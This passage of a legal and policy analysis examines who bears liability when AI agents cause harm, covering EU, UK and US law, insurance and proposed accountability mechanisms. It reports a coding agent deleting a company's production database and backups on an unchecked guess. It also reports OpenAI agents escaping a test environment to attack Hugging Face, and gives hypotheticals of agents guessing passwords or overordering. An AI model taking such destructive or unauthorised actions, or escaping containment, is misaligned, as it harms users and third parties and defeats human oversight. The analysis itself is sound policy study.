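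4. If the disclosed evidence is still too complex for her to prove the defect or the link, she has to show only that it is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works.
5. The developer can try to disprove anything the court has presumed.

The developer's best remaining defence may be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the developer controlled the product. The preamble's statement about unexpected behaviour would mean very little if developers could usually use this defence for any strange behaviour a model had learned. The defence should fail if researchers already knew that models of this type could behave dangerously, even if nobody had predicted such behaviour in this particular setting. Countries can also decline to offer the defence, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue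 to exclude it.

A contract cannot limit what a manufacturer owes the injured person under the directive. However, only human beings can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. The baker can recover £6,700 for her hand and freezer. She can't recover for the oven, because she used it only for work, or for the sales she lost because of the damage to it. She could still claim for the freezer if she also kept the shop's butter in it, because the directive covers property used for both private and work purposes. But she couldn't claim for data that she used even partly for work.

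The directive's preamble states that pure economic loss does not by itself create liability. Savers who lose money through Ardwell's pension system therefore have no claim under the directive, and Ardwell has none for an overpriced contract. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts these rules with an October warning from the bank JPMorgan Chase that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any losses themselves.

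The directive also depends on national laws, and many countries are behind in passing them. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their laws and that 12 other countries had drafts. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company.

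Great Britain still has a 1987 Act, but it is doubtful whether software alone counts as a product under it. In the US, the answer varies by state and remains contested. Florida's June 2026 lawsuit over ChatGPT claims both negligence and strict liability, which means liability without proof of carelessness (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)).

### The AI Liability Directive

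In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to help people whose claims depended on proving fault. It would have let courts order AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*. It could have helped people recover some financial losses, but only in countries whose law already compensated such losses.

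The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because there was "no foreseeable agreement" on it, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. The withdrawal became official that October. The European Parliament's internal market committee considered the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. The announcement came just after US Vice-President JD Vance criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

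*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. That is a reasonable answer on prevention, but the Act creates no right to compensation. At most, an injured person can use a breach of a duty under the Act as evidence of fault.

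### The deployer's responsibility for its own operations

If one of Ardwell's engineers had carelessly caused the surge, Ardwell would have been liable even if it had chosen, trained and supervised the engineer perfectly. This rule, called vicarious liability, normally requires a person to have done something wrong, and software cannot commit a legal wrong. So when Ardwell replaces the engineer with an AI system, the baker may lose her simplest claim and have to find someone who was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the system.

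Baker McKenzie expects vicarious liability and similar principles to lead courts towards holding the business behind an AI agent liable. That would be fair, because automating a job should not reduce what a company owes the public. But courts would have to extend the rule to reach that result. The Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap by covering injuries and damage to private property, but it does not cover damage to business property, such as a baker's oven.

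Other duties fall directly on the business, and autonomy barely affects them. In the UK, a private investor can sue an authorised firm for a loss caused by its breach of many of the FCA's rules. A saver with unsuitable investments has to show that Ardwell broke the suitability rule and that the breach caused the loss, but does not have to show that anyone was careless or explain how the model worked. This right covers purely financial losses, which the directive does not.

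### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* reproduces the text.

Legislators clarified in September 2025 that the same law preserves other defences, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis. A defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that another company was partly at fault. For example, Ardwell might claim that lightning caused a surge or that the developer hid a known fault.

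AB 316 would stop Ardwell from telling a Californian court that the system had acted by itself, but Ardwell could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable because no reasonable company would have expected the system to act that way. The claimant would also still have to prove negligence or another legal wrong. AB 316 therefore changes less than it first appears to, but it should prevent the worst outcome, in which the developer and the deployer both blame the software and nobody pays.

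### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test area, it found mismatched login details and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. The deletion took about nine seconds and removed both the live data and the backups stored with it.

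At least four companies contributed to the deletion. PocketOS had left a powerful access token, which works like a password, where the agent could find it. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the company did not know the token could delete live data. Railway, which hosted the data, allowed software to delete it immediately. Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, explains that people using its website had 48 hours to undo a deletion. Cursor's safeguards did not stop the command, and Anthropic's model guessed that the deletion would affect only the test area.

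A different choice by any one of the four would probably have prevented the loss, so causation rules none of them out and a court would have to compare their faults. Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, while Crane blamed the lack of any confirmation step. Both criticisms are fair. The agent also wrote a confession that it had guessed without checking, but this is weak evidence of why it acted.

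Suppose a rental business sued PocketOS in California. Crane wrote that the agent had acted "entirely on its own initiative", but AB 316 would prevent PocketOS from using that as a defence, because PocketOS had used the AI. PocketOS could still argue that Railway and Cursor should share the blame. The EU's directive would not help the rental business, because it is a company and the data was for professional use.

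Railway restored the data within half an hour of its chief executive speaking to Crane, and now applies the same 48-hour delay to software. The remaining harm was about 30 hours of disruption, mostly pure economic loss. How much a rental business could recover would therefore depend mainly on its contract with PocketOS.

### Three losses at Ardwell

Liability caps, insurance and special rules for utilities often affect who bears the loss more than fault does. Suppose Ardwell can prove in each of these cases that the developer broke its contract.

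Ardwell's pension system moves cautious savers into risky funds, which fall by €3 million. Suitable funds would have fallen by €600,000 in the same market, so the error cost the savers €2.4 million. Ardwell owes them that amount because it had a duty to choose suitable investments. The developer's liability is capped at a year's fees, or €400,000. Ardwell pays the first €250,000 of the remaining €2 million, and its professional indemnity insurance, which covers claims by clients, pays the rest.

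That assumes the policy covers AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, and at least one insurer has drafted a broader exclusion for professional policies. If Ardwell's policy had such an exclusion, Ardwell would pay the whole €2 million. If the policy doesn't mention AI, Ardwell should ask the insurer to confirm the cover in writing before the system starts trading. A later section considers whether the law should make such insurance compulsory.

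The overpriced contract is worse for Ardwell. If it has to honour the order and pay €4.8 million for parts worth €480,000, it loses €4.32 million. The developer's liability is capped at €150,000. Liability insurance covers harm that Ardwell causes to others, not the price it agreed to pay, and fraud insurance doesn't apply because nobody deceived anyone. Ardwell therefore bears €4.17 million. It could try to negotiate a higher cap, but a developer that earns €150,000 a year is unlikely to accept a risk of several million. The earlier suggestion of a €50,000 limit per order would protect Ardwell much better.

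In a blackout, Ardwell's customers may bear most of the loss. Suppose the grid system cuts off a German city for six hours. Food worth €40 spoils in each of 90,000 homes, a surge when the power returns destroys €600 of appliances in each of 500 homes, and 5,000 businesses each lose €3,000 of profit. The total is €18.9 million.

German rules presume that the network company was at fault, so Ardwell has to prove otherwise. For damaged property, a company that was ordinarily careless pays up to €5,000 per customer, subject to an overall limit. For purely financial losses, the rules presume gross negligence, but a company that disproves it pays nothing for those losses. An AI system that nobody can explain therefore makes it harder for Ardwell to defend itself, rather than harder for customers to claim. If Ardwell's records show that it was at most ordinarily careless, it owes €3.9 million for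 food and appliances, and the businesses bear their own €15 million in financial losses. Without such records, it could owe the full €18.9 million.

In the first case, the developer pays its €1 million cap, and insurance covers the remaining €2.9 million except for the first €500,000.

| Loss | Total | Developer pays | Insurer pays | Ardwell bears | Customers bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad investments | €2.4m | €0.4m | €1.75m | €0.25m | None |
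| Overpriced contract | €4.32m | €0.15m | None | €4.17m | None |
| Blackout | €18.9m | €1m | €2.4m | €0.5m | €15m |

If the insurance policy excluded AI, Ardwell would bear the insurer's share of the loss. The cap on the developer's liability limits only what Ardwell can claim. Once Germany's version of the Product Liability Directive applies, households could claim directly from the developer, without a cap, for their appliances and perhaps their food. Few people would sue over €40 of food unless they could do so as a group.

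American utilities often have even stronger protection. The terms they file with state regulators commonly limit liability for outages to gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. Even when a utility has been grossly negligent, an injured person may be unable to recover. In *Strauss v Belle Realty* (1985), a 77-year-old tenant fell on a dark staircase during New York's 1977 blackout. The state's highest court held that the electricity company owed him no duty, because the landlord was its customer for the building's common areas. The court feared that wider liability would be crushing.

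The usual argument for these limits is that customers would otherwise pay for unlimited liability through their bills. That argument is reasonable for storms and falling trees but weaker for a system that a company installed to save money, because the company keeps at least some of the savings while its customers bear most of the risk. Regulators could make the limits conditional on independent protective equipment and a tested fallback.

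### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A government can also act against a developer without waiting for victims to sue. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days in July. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, and they escaped from what was supposed to be an isolated environment.

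Bonta alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and misled people about its safety practices. He is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a community shares. He wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, impose civil penalties and take any profits from the alleged violations.

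OpenAI says California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. The case is at an early stage, and the court has not ruled on the allegations.

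The size of the penalties would depend on how the court counted violations. The maximum is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The complaint says OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If the court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, the maximum would be $200,000 for each defendant. If it instead found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each person as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant.

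Neither of the laws Bonta chose requires proof that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. A hacking charge would be much harder to prove because, as the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm has pointed out, hacking statutes require intent. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies to someone who intentionally enters a computer without permission, and a company that sues under it has to prove the same thing. Courts look for that intent in a person, as they do in market manipulation cases. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, wrote in August that nobody could yet say who was liable when an agent broke into a company without being told to.

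Intent is much harder to prove when an agent finds its own way into a website than when a developer builds it to log in and keeps running it after the owner objects. Suppose Ardwell's contract system guessed a supplier's password to see the supplier's costs. If no employee knew, the supplier would probably have to rely on negligence, and what it spent investigating might count as pure economic loss. Hugging Face could have the same difficulty if it sued OpenAI, and any civil penalties California wins would go to public funds.

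## Choosing among the accountability mechanisms regulators have considered

California is suing OpenAI under laws that long predate AI agents. Some regulators think accountability should generally work this way, because existing laws cover businesses that use AI and only need to be enforced. Politicians, researchers and businesses have proposed additions, including a public registry of AI agents, compulsory insurance and legal personhood for AI systems.

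### Enforcing the law that already exists

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thinks it is too early for new laws on AI agents. The FTC enforces federal consumer protection law, including a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) reports that Ferguson, speaking at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, said he would consider new powers only if product liability and consumer protection law proved inadequate. He compared AI agents to tools, saying that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also objected to people talking about agents as if they were human, because this helps companies avoid blame.

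That comparison works when a system follows its instructions, but cases are harder when it does something nobody told it to do, such as ordering 40 relays instead of four.

Under Ferguson, the FTC has reportedly opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, partly over agents that operated outside their test environments. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubts the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation while also seeking exemptions from competition law. He has also said that "audit trails tell the real story", which Zweifel-Keegan thinks will in practice force companies to log who authorised each task and what limits applied. Ferguson's remark, made at an event, is not binding, but Ardwell would certainly want such logs if the FTC investigated it.

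Ferguson's approach is weaker against developers. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. He argued that possible misuse by other people did not prove a substantial injury. On this view, existing law may not apply to a developer until its product has hurt someone. The FTC has since cancelled the order against Rytr.

The four UK regulators in the DRCF have taken a similar position on "personal AI agents", which act for consumers. Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), sets out how existing law applies to these agents and what work the regulators already have under way. Their letter of 16 November to the Chancellor and three other ministers describes their joint work and what they expect of firms launching such products (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore (2026), in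 *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the regulators' complaint that firms' engagement with them "has not been consistently early or open". He adds that, as far as he knows, the government has published no position on agents that use public services on people's behalf.

Neither document creates a legal duty, and both concern AI agents that act for consumers, not systems like Ardwell's. But the regulators rely on existing law, as the CMA does for businesses that use AI agents.

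Six months earlier, businesses had given the same regulators a less clear-cut account. In April 2026, after meetings with firms, the DRCF's chief executive, Kate Jones, wrote that "liability becomes blurry as agents make autonomous decisions". Firms had said that responsibility gets divided when another company's agent works inside their own systems. Consent can also become unclear, because an agent may keep working long after the user's original request. One suggestion was to make an agent's authority expire, so that an agent looking for a mortgage stops once the customer has one.

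Data protection law has a similar problem. It gives different duties to a "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, and a "processor", which handles the data on the controller's behalf. SCL's *When AI Acts* reports that the UK's data protection regulator finds it hard to tell which company is which when one supplies the model, another the tools and a third the data.

The October statement and the April findings are compatible, because existing law can cover an agent's mistake and still leave three companies arguing about which of them broke the law. Firms also have an interest in calling liability unclear, since the "tiered accountability" some of them want could reduce their own share. Even so, having to sue three companies to find the responsible one is a real problem.

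Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, would keep existing law and adjust it in a few places. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes treating flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. In US law, a manufacturer is liable for such a defect even if it was careful, so an injured person would not have to show who at the developer made a mistake. Adjusting the law this way is cheaper than creating a new authority. Anyone proposing a larger change should identify the gap that enforcement and small adjustments would leave.

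### A public registry of AI agents

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would have the FTC keep a registry of trusted agents. He released a draft for comment on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. It is before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), so it is not yet law. The bill covers agents that individuals authorise to shop or manage accounts for them on large online platforms. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes these as platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers. Ardwell's three systems would fall outside the bill, but legislators could copy its design for systems like these.

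Senator Mark Warner's office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), which explains the June draft, sets out roughly this process:

1. The company offering an agent registers with the FTC, which evaluates the agent within 180 days.
2. Large platforms must let registered agents in through an interface built for them, on the same terms as a human user.
3. A platform can refuse an agent if its provider is unregistered or repeatedly commits fraud, or if the user has withdrawn consent. If it refuses for security reasons, the provider has a proposed 14 days to fix the problem and can appeal to the FTC.
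4. The FTC can remove providers that repeatedly break their duties.

CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes the list as a way to establish human ownership of agents. The list would do for agents some of what company registration does for firms, the comparison Hadfield and Koh draw. The EU's AI Act will create a narrower version by requiring providers to register systems it lists as high-risk. Infrastructure systems like Ardwell's go into national registers instead of the EU's central database.

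A dishonest provider could choose not to register. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and visit a platform as if they were the user. Such an agent would never use the special interface, so the platform might not know it was there. The best reply is that a platform that offers registered agents fair access can more easily justify blocking agents that pose as people than a platform that shuts out every agent but its own.

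Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, raises a political objection. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. An FTC that decides who may sell AI agents could therefore come under pressure to favour a president's allies. Published criteria and a right of appeal to a court would reduce this risk, though a small provider might go out of business before it won its appeal.

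### A duty of loyalty

The Warner bill would also create duties like those of a fiduciary. An agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of a prudent person and keep real-time records. The provider would have to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply. Users could not waive these protections, and the FTC could count each affected user as a separate violation.

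Suppose an agent can book the same hotel room through two websites, one of which pays the agent's provider a $10 commission. Warner's office suggests that providers could earn such commissions as long as the agent does not put the commissions ahead of the user's interests. Under that rule, choosing the website that pays commission would probably be lawful if both charged the same price, but not if it cost the user $30 more.

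This would help with unintended conflicts of interest, which the SEC's withdrawn proposal addressed in finance. The FTC would look at what the agent did and what the provider did to prevent it, so it would not have to prove that anyone meant to cheat the user.

Goodman doubts that anyone can measure loyalty well. People care about price, quality, ethics and status, often all at once, and an agent has to guess how much each matters. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets one far more expensive than expected. The result could be due to disloyalty or a reasonable misunderstanding.

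A single booking may never settle the question, but the paired test suggested for Ardwell's pension system could help. Suppose a tester gave the agent 100 pairs of equally good hotels, with only one in each pair paying commission, and varied which came first. An agent that ignored commission would choose the paying hotel about 50 times. It would choose it 70 or more times by luck in only about one test in 25,000. The test shows whether the agent is biased, though not what a particular user wanted.

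The duty may also fail to cover the company with the most influence. Christina Lee, in a forthcoming article summarised by The Regulatory Review, calls developers "shadow principals" because they shape what an agent does without fitting any category in agency law. The bill would cover the provider that offers the agent, but if a different company trained the agent's underlying model, that company might owe the user nothing.

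The duty also would not help a business on the other side of a bad deal. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not settle when an agent legally binds its user, or who bears the loss if the agent exceeds its authority. The June draft would only have the FTC develop proposals for preventing harm to businesses from agents' fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes.

### Identities that lead to a responsible party

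Suppose one of Ardwell's suppliers receives an order from an agent that claims to represent Ardwell. A verifiable identity would let the supplier check that claim before it ships the goods. Like the signed mandates described earlier, the agent's digital credential would state what Ardwell had authorised and until when. The supplier's software would also check that Ardwell had not cancelled the credential.

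*Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes researchers' proposals for such IDs, which users and auditors could consult. The IDs are part of a larger plan to link actions to particular agents, govern how agents deal with each other, and detect and sometimes reverse harmful actions. Firms that spoke to the DRCF suggested "Know-Your-Agent" checks, similar to a bank's checks on new customers. The Warner bill would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity and authority.

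No general law requires AI agents to carry such an identity, but a credential could link an agent to either of two existing ways of identifying a company. The first is the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code linked to a public record of the company. An EU investment firm cannot trade for a company that doesn't have one. The second is the "qualified electronic seal". EU law presumes that a document bearing a company's seal came from that company and that nobody has altered it.

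Requiring agents to identify their owners fills the first gap, the missing decision-maker, better than any other proposal. But the owner may be a company with only €100 to pay damages. Requiring identification from every agent would also let websites track what people read and buy, which seems too great a loss of privacy for preventing mistaken orders. The rule could instead apply only when an agent commits someone to a payment or a contract. For small purchases, the company that issued the agent's credential could keep the owner's name and disclose it only in a dispute.

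### Approval before deployment

The FCA's authorisation regime is the most established form of prior approval for the kinds of business discussed here. Stan reports that the FCA applies it to AI agents to guard against scams and to make sure consumers can get support and redress. The FCA checks a company's finances, managers and business plan. It does not generally test each algorithm, so a licensed company can replace its model without asking for approval.

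Approving each system would be stricter. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for self-driving vehicles and makes a company responsible for how each approved type drives. Interface uses the Act as a model for AI agents in general, arguing that responsibility should move to developers as users lose control. Under that approach, the developer would be responsible for the grid system's decisions if Ardwell could only turn it on and off. Ardwell should still share responsibility if it set the system's goals or chose the protective equipment around it.

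From December 2027, the AI Act requires developers of AI systems for critical infrastructure to assess their own systems against the high-risk requirements before selling them. No independent body checks the result. This saves time but relies on the company that has the most to gain from a favourable assessment.

Approval suits products that stay the same, but AI systems rarely do. If a regulator takes six months to approve a model and the developer releases a new version every two months, the approved version is three releases old before anyone can use it. The delay may even be dangerous if a newer version fixes a fault.

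Medical regulation offers a partial solution. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices include a plan for future changes in their application, then make the approved changes without applying again. An energy regulator could likewise approve the voltage limits, the independent relays and the tests that each new model must pass, and let Ardwell update the model within those constraints. This works because the regulator can specify an unsafe voltage in advance, but it would be much harder to specify every unwise contract.

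### Compulsory insurance or capital

A business can have a licence and a verified identity and still be unable to pay for the damage its AI system causes. The law firm Clifford Chance describes a model in which companies that deploy certain high-risk AI systems must either carry insurance or contribute to a pooled compensation fund. In October 2020, the European Parliament recommended making operators of high-risk systems liable without proof of carelessness and requiring them to insure themselves, up to €2 million per incident for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property. The European Commission did not adopt this recommendation, and the AI Liability Directive it proposed and later withdrew contained no insurance requirement.

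Compulsory insurance has good precedents, since drivers and nuclear power station operators must already have it. An insurer also has its own reasons to examine a system. It might charge Ardwell less if separate software blocked every order above €50,000, and the lower premium could change Ardwell's behaviour faster than the distant prospect of a lawsuit.

Insurers know how often drivers crash, but have little experience of AI agents. Suppose a fault would cost €4 million. If the chance of a fault is 1% a year, the average annual loss is €40,000, and an insurer might charge €60,000 a year. If the insurer knows only that the chance is between 0.2% and 5%, the average loss could be from €8,000 to €200,000. Many customers may also use the same model. If 1,000 businesses each paid €60,000 a year and one faulty update hit 300 of them, the insurer would owe €1.2 billion, or 20 years of premiums.

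Some insurers are already excluding AI from their policies. A law requiring insurance that nobody would sell would amount to a ban. Legislators could avoid this by capping the required cover and having the state share extreme losses, as the UK government does for terrorism insurance. The public would then carry some of the risk, so the businesses should pay for that protection.

Capital requirements are simpler than insurance, because a business sets aside its own money and no insurer has to calculate a premium. EU and UK investment firms must generally hold capital equal to at least a quarter of their annual fixed costs. If Ardwell's pension business had annual fixed costs of €8 million, it would need at least €2 million, slightly less than the €2.4 million the savers lost in the earlier example. The SEC sets no general minimum for US investment advisers. Extending capital requirements to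 every business with an AI purchasing agent would mainly hurt small companies, which would have to set money aside for a loss that a spending limit could prevent.

### Independent audit

Kolt and colleagues compiled a public index of 67 AI agents and found that fewer than 10% of the developers reported an external safety evaluation and fewer than 20% disclosed a formal safety policy. Kolt described the index in March 2025, so the figures may have changed. They still show why a buyer might want an auditor's opinion.

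The Warner bill would let the FTC recognise independent bodies to certify agents. The FTC would presume that a certified agent complied with its duties unless evidence showed otherwise. In UK finance, the FCA can already order an authorised firm to pay for a report by an outside expert. Grid companies in North America also face compliance audits, but these check whether the companies meet reliability standards, not whether an AI model makes good decisions.

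Goodman, who led a 2024 US government report on how to encourage independent AI auditing, objects mainly on technical grounds. An audit under the Warner bill would need reliable records of what an agent did and why, and she points out that reliable explanations of an agent's reasoning do not exist yet. When several agents interact, it may also be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them. But she doesn't think these problems rule out the bill's approach, because legislation can push the industry to develop better methods.

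An auditor can also test whether a limit works without knowing why a model acts as it does. If an auditor sends Ardwell's order program 500 realistic test orders that exceed its authority and the program blocks them all, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it lets through fewer than 0.6% of such orders. This is good evidence that the limit works, but not that it is sensible or that the negotiator gets good prices.

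Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which is a harder problem. A certifier that refuses too many agents may lose customers to a more lenient one, and the presumption in the Warner bill would make a leniently granted certificate valuable in court. The FCA can avoid this by appointing the expert itself and billing the firm. Ardwell could ask its regulators to approve its choice of auditor.

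### Making the AI system a legal person

In a non-binding resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots a new legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Commission never proposed such a status. In its October 2020 resolution, the Parliament said that AI systems should not have legal personality.

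Some US states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny it to animals and natural features.

The case for personhood is that an injured party would always know whom to sue. Clifford Chance accepts that this might create certainty but warns that it could let the people behind the system escape responsibility too easily. Suppose Ardwell made its negotiator a legal person and gave it €10,000. The negotiator saves Ardwell €300,000 a year, and then agrees to pay €4.8 million for the switchgear parts. If the negotiator is the buyer, the seller can recover only the €10,000, while Ardwell keeps its savings and sets up a new negotiator.

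Supporters of legal personhood for AI can reply that limited companies also protect their owners from debts, and society accepts that because it encourages investment. But a company has directors whom a court can disqualify or sometimes hold personally liable. An AI system held liable would need enough money or insurance to pay claims, and legislators can require Ardwell to have these without making the software a person.

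State bans on legal personhood for AI may not prevent software from controlling a company. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that US company law may let people set up a company, give software control of it and then withdraw. The company would be the legal person, so the bans might not apply. Requiring every company to have a human manager would address this more directly.

The Regulatory Review also describes a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to put legal duties on AI agents without necessarily making them legal persons. Developers would design agents for high-stakes work to refuse to act illegally, even when their users wanted them to. This is a useful design standard because, for example, a purchasing agent that refused to deceive suppliers would prevent harm. But when an agent failed, someone would still have to decide which company should pay for the damage.

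### How the mechanisms compare

The table scores each mechanism against five things that existing rules tend to assume: an identifiable decision-maker, a state of mind, reasons that someone can examine, action slow enough to supervise ("speed" in the table) and a party able to pay. A mechanism scores on each one that it supplies or makes unnecessary. For the proposals, the table lists only what they would add to existing rules. The scores are judgements about businesses like Ardwell rather than measurements.

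| Mechanism | Investment | Contracts | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior managers regime (UK, in force) | Decision-maker, state of mind | None | None |
| Trading controls (US, EU and UK, in force) | State of mind, speed | None | None |
| Capital rules for investment firms (EU and UK, in force) | Payer (partly) | None | None |
| Electronic contracting statutes (US, in force) | None | Decision-maker | None |
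| NIS2 (EU) and NERC standards (North America), in force | None | None | Decision-maker |
| AB 316 (California, in force) | Decision-maker (partly) | Decision-maker (partly) | Decision-maker (partly) |
| Product Liability Directive (EU, for products sold after 8 December 2026) | None | None | State of mind, reasons (both partly) |
| AI Act high-risk duties (EU, from December 2027) | None | None | Reasons (partly) |
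| Public registry (proposed) | None | Decision-maker (partly) | None |
| Duty of loyalty (proposed) | None | State of mind (partly) | None |
| Verifiable identity (proposed) | Decision-maker (partly) | Decision-maker | Decision-maker (partly) |
| Approval of each system (proposed) | None | Speed (partly) | Speed |
| Compulsory insurance or capital (proposed) | Payer | Payer (partly) | Payer (partly) |
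| Independent audit (proposed) | Reasons (partly) | Reasons (partly) | Reasons (partly) |
| Legal personhood (proposed) | None | None | None |

AB 316 gets a partial score in every field because it rules out only one defence. Audits also get a partial score in every field because they can show how a system behaves and whether its limits work, but rarely why it took a particular action. Legal personhood scores zero because it would make the AI a decision-maker and payer in name only.

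**Investment.** The senior managers regime makes a named person answerable for taking reasonable steps, so the FCA does not have to prove intent. Trading controls act as fast as the system, and a broker can break the rules on them without intending harm. A firm's minimum capital may not cover the loss. A registry or a new duty of loyalty would add nothing for a licensed manager that is already on a public register and owes such duties. Identifying agents would help mainly with those that trade from a crypto wallet without a broker. Regulatory approval of each system scores nothing because firms must already test their trading algorithms and have a named person authorise them, though a regulator's check would be more independent. Insurance would matter most in the US, where advisers have no general capital requirement.

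**Contracts.** US statutes treat the negotiator's order as Ardwell's act, but a supplier still has to know that the order came from Ardwell. Identity would let the supplier check this, whereas a registry would show only which company provides the agent. Under the duty of loyalty, the agent's own user would not have to prove intent, but the other party still would, so the duty would not have changed the outcome of *Quoine*. Requiring approval for a negotiator would allow some checks before it acts, but no regulator could foresee every deal. Insurance would help only partly, because ordinary liability policies do not cover the price a business has agreed to pay.

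**Infrastructure.** The network company is easy to identify, and NIS2 makes its management responsible for security while NERC requires certified operators. A registry would therefore add little, though giving agents identities would show which supplier's agent changed a setting. Under the Product Liability Directive, injured people do not have to prove carelessness or explain how the AI works, but the directive does not cover damage to business property. The logs required by the AI Act record events but may not explain them, and the human oversight it requires is too slow for the fastest failures. Approval scores well because engineers can test physical limits before the system runs. Insurance pays only what the company owes, so it would not have covered the €15 million that businesses lost in the earlier blackout. A duty of loyalty does not fit a system that may have to cut off one customer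 to protect another.

Regulators can use the more demanding mechanisms in finance because customers entrust their savings to a limited number of licensed firms, which have compliance staff and can lose their licences. Businesses don't need a licence to make ordinary contracts, and nearly all of the UK's more than five million businesses make them, while the FCA regulates about 40,000 firms. A €30,000 audit might be reasonable for a pension manager with €500 million of other people's money, but it would make no sense for a bakery whose ordering agent saves €4,000 a year on flour.

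The risks also differ, because a saver cannot easily judge or limit what a pension manager's AI system does, whereas two businesses can decide how much to trust each other's agents. A supplier could accept any order below €1,000, ask for a verified identity above that, and require a deposit or bank guarantee above €100,000. Legislators could help without making businesses get permission before they use purchasing software. They could make identities work across borders and adopt a rule like Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law for obvious mistakes.
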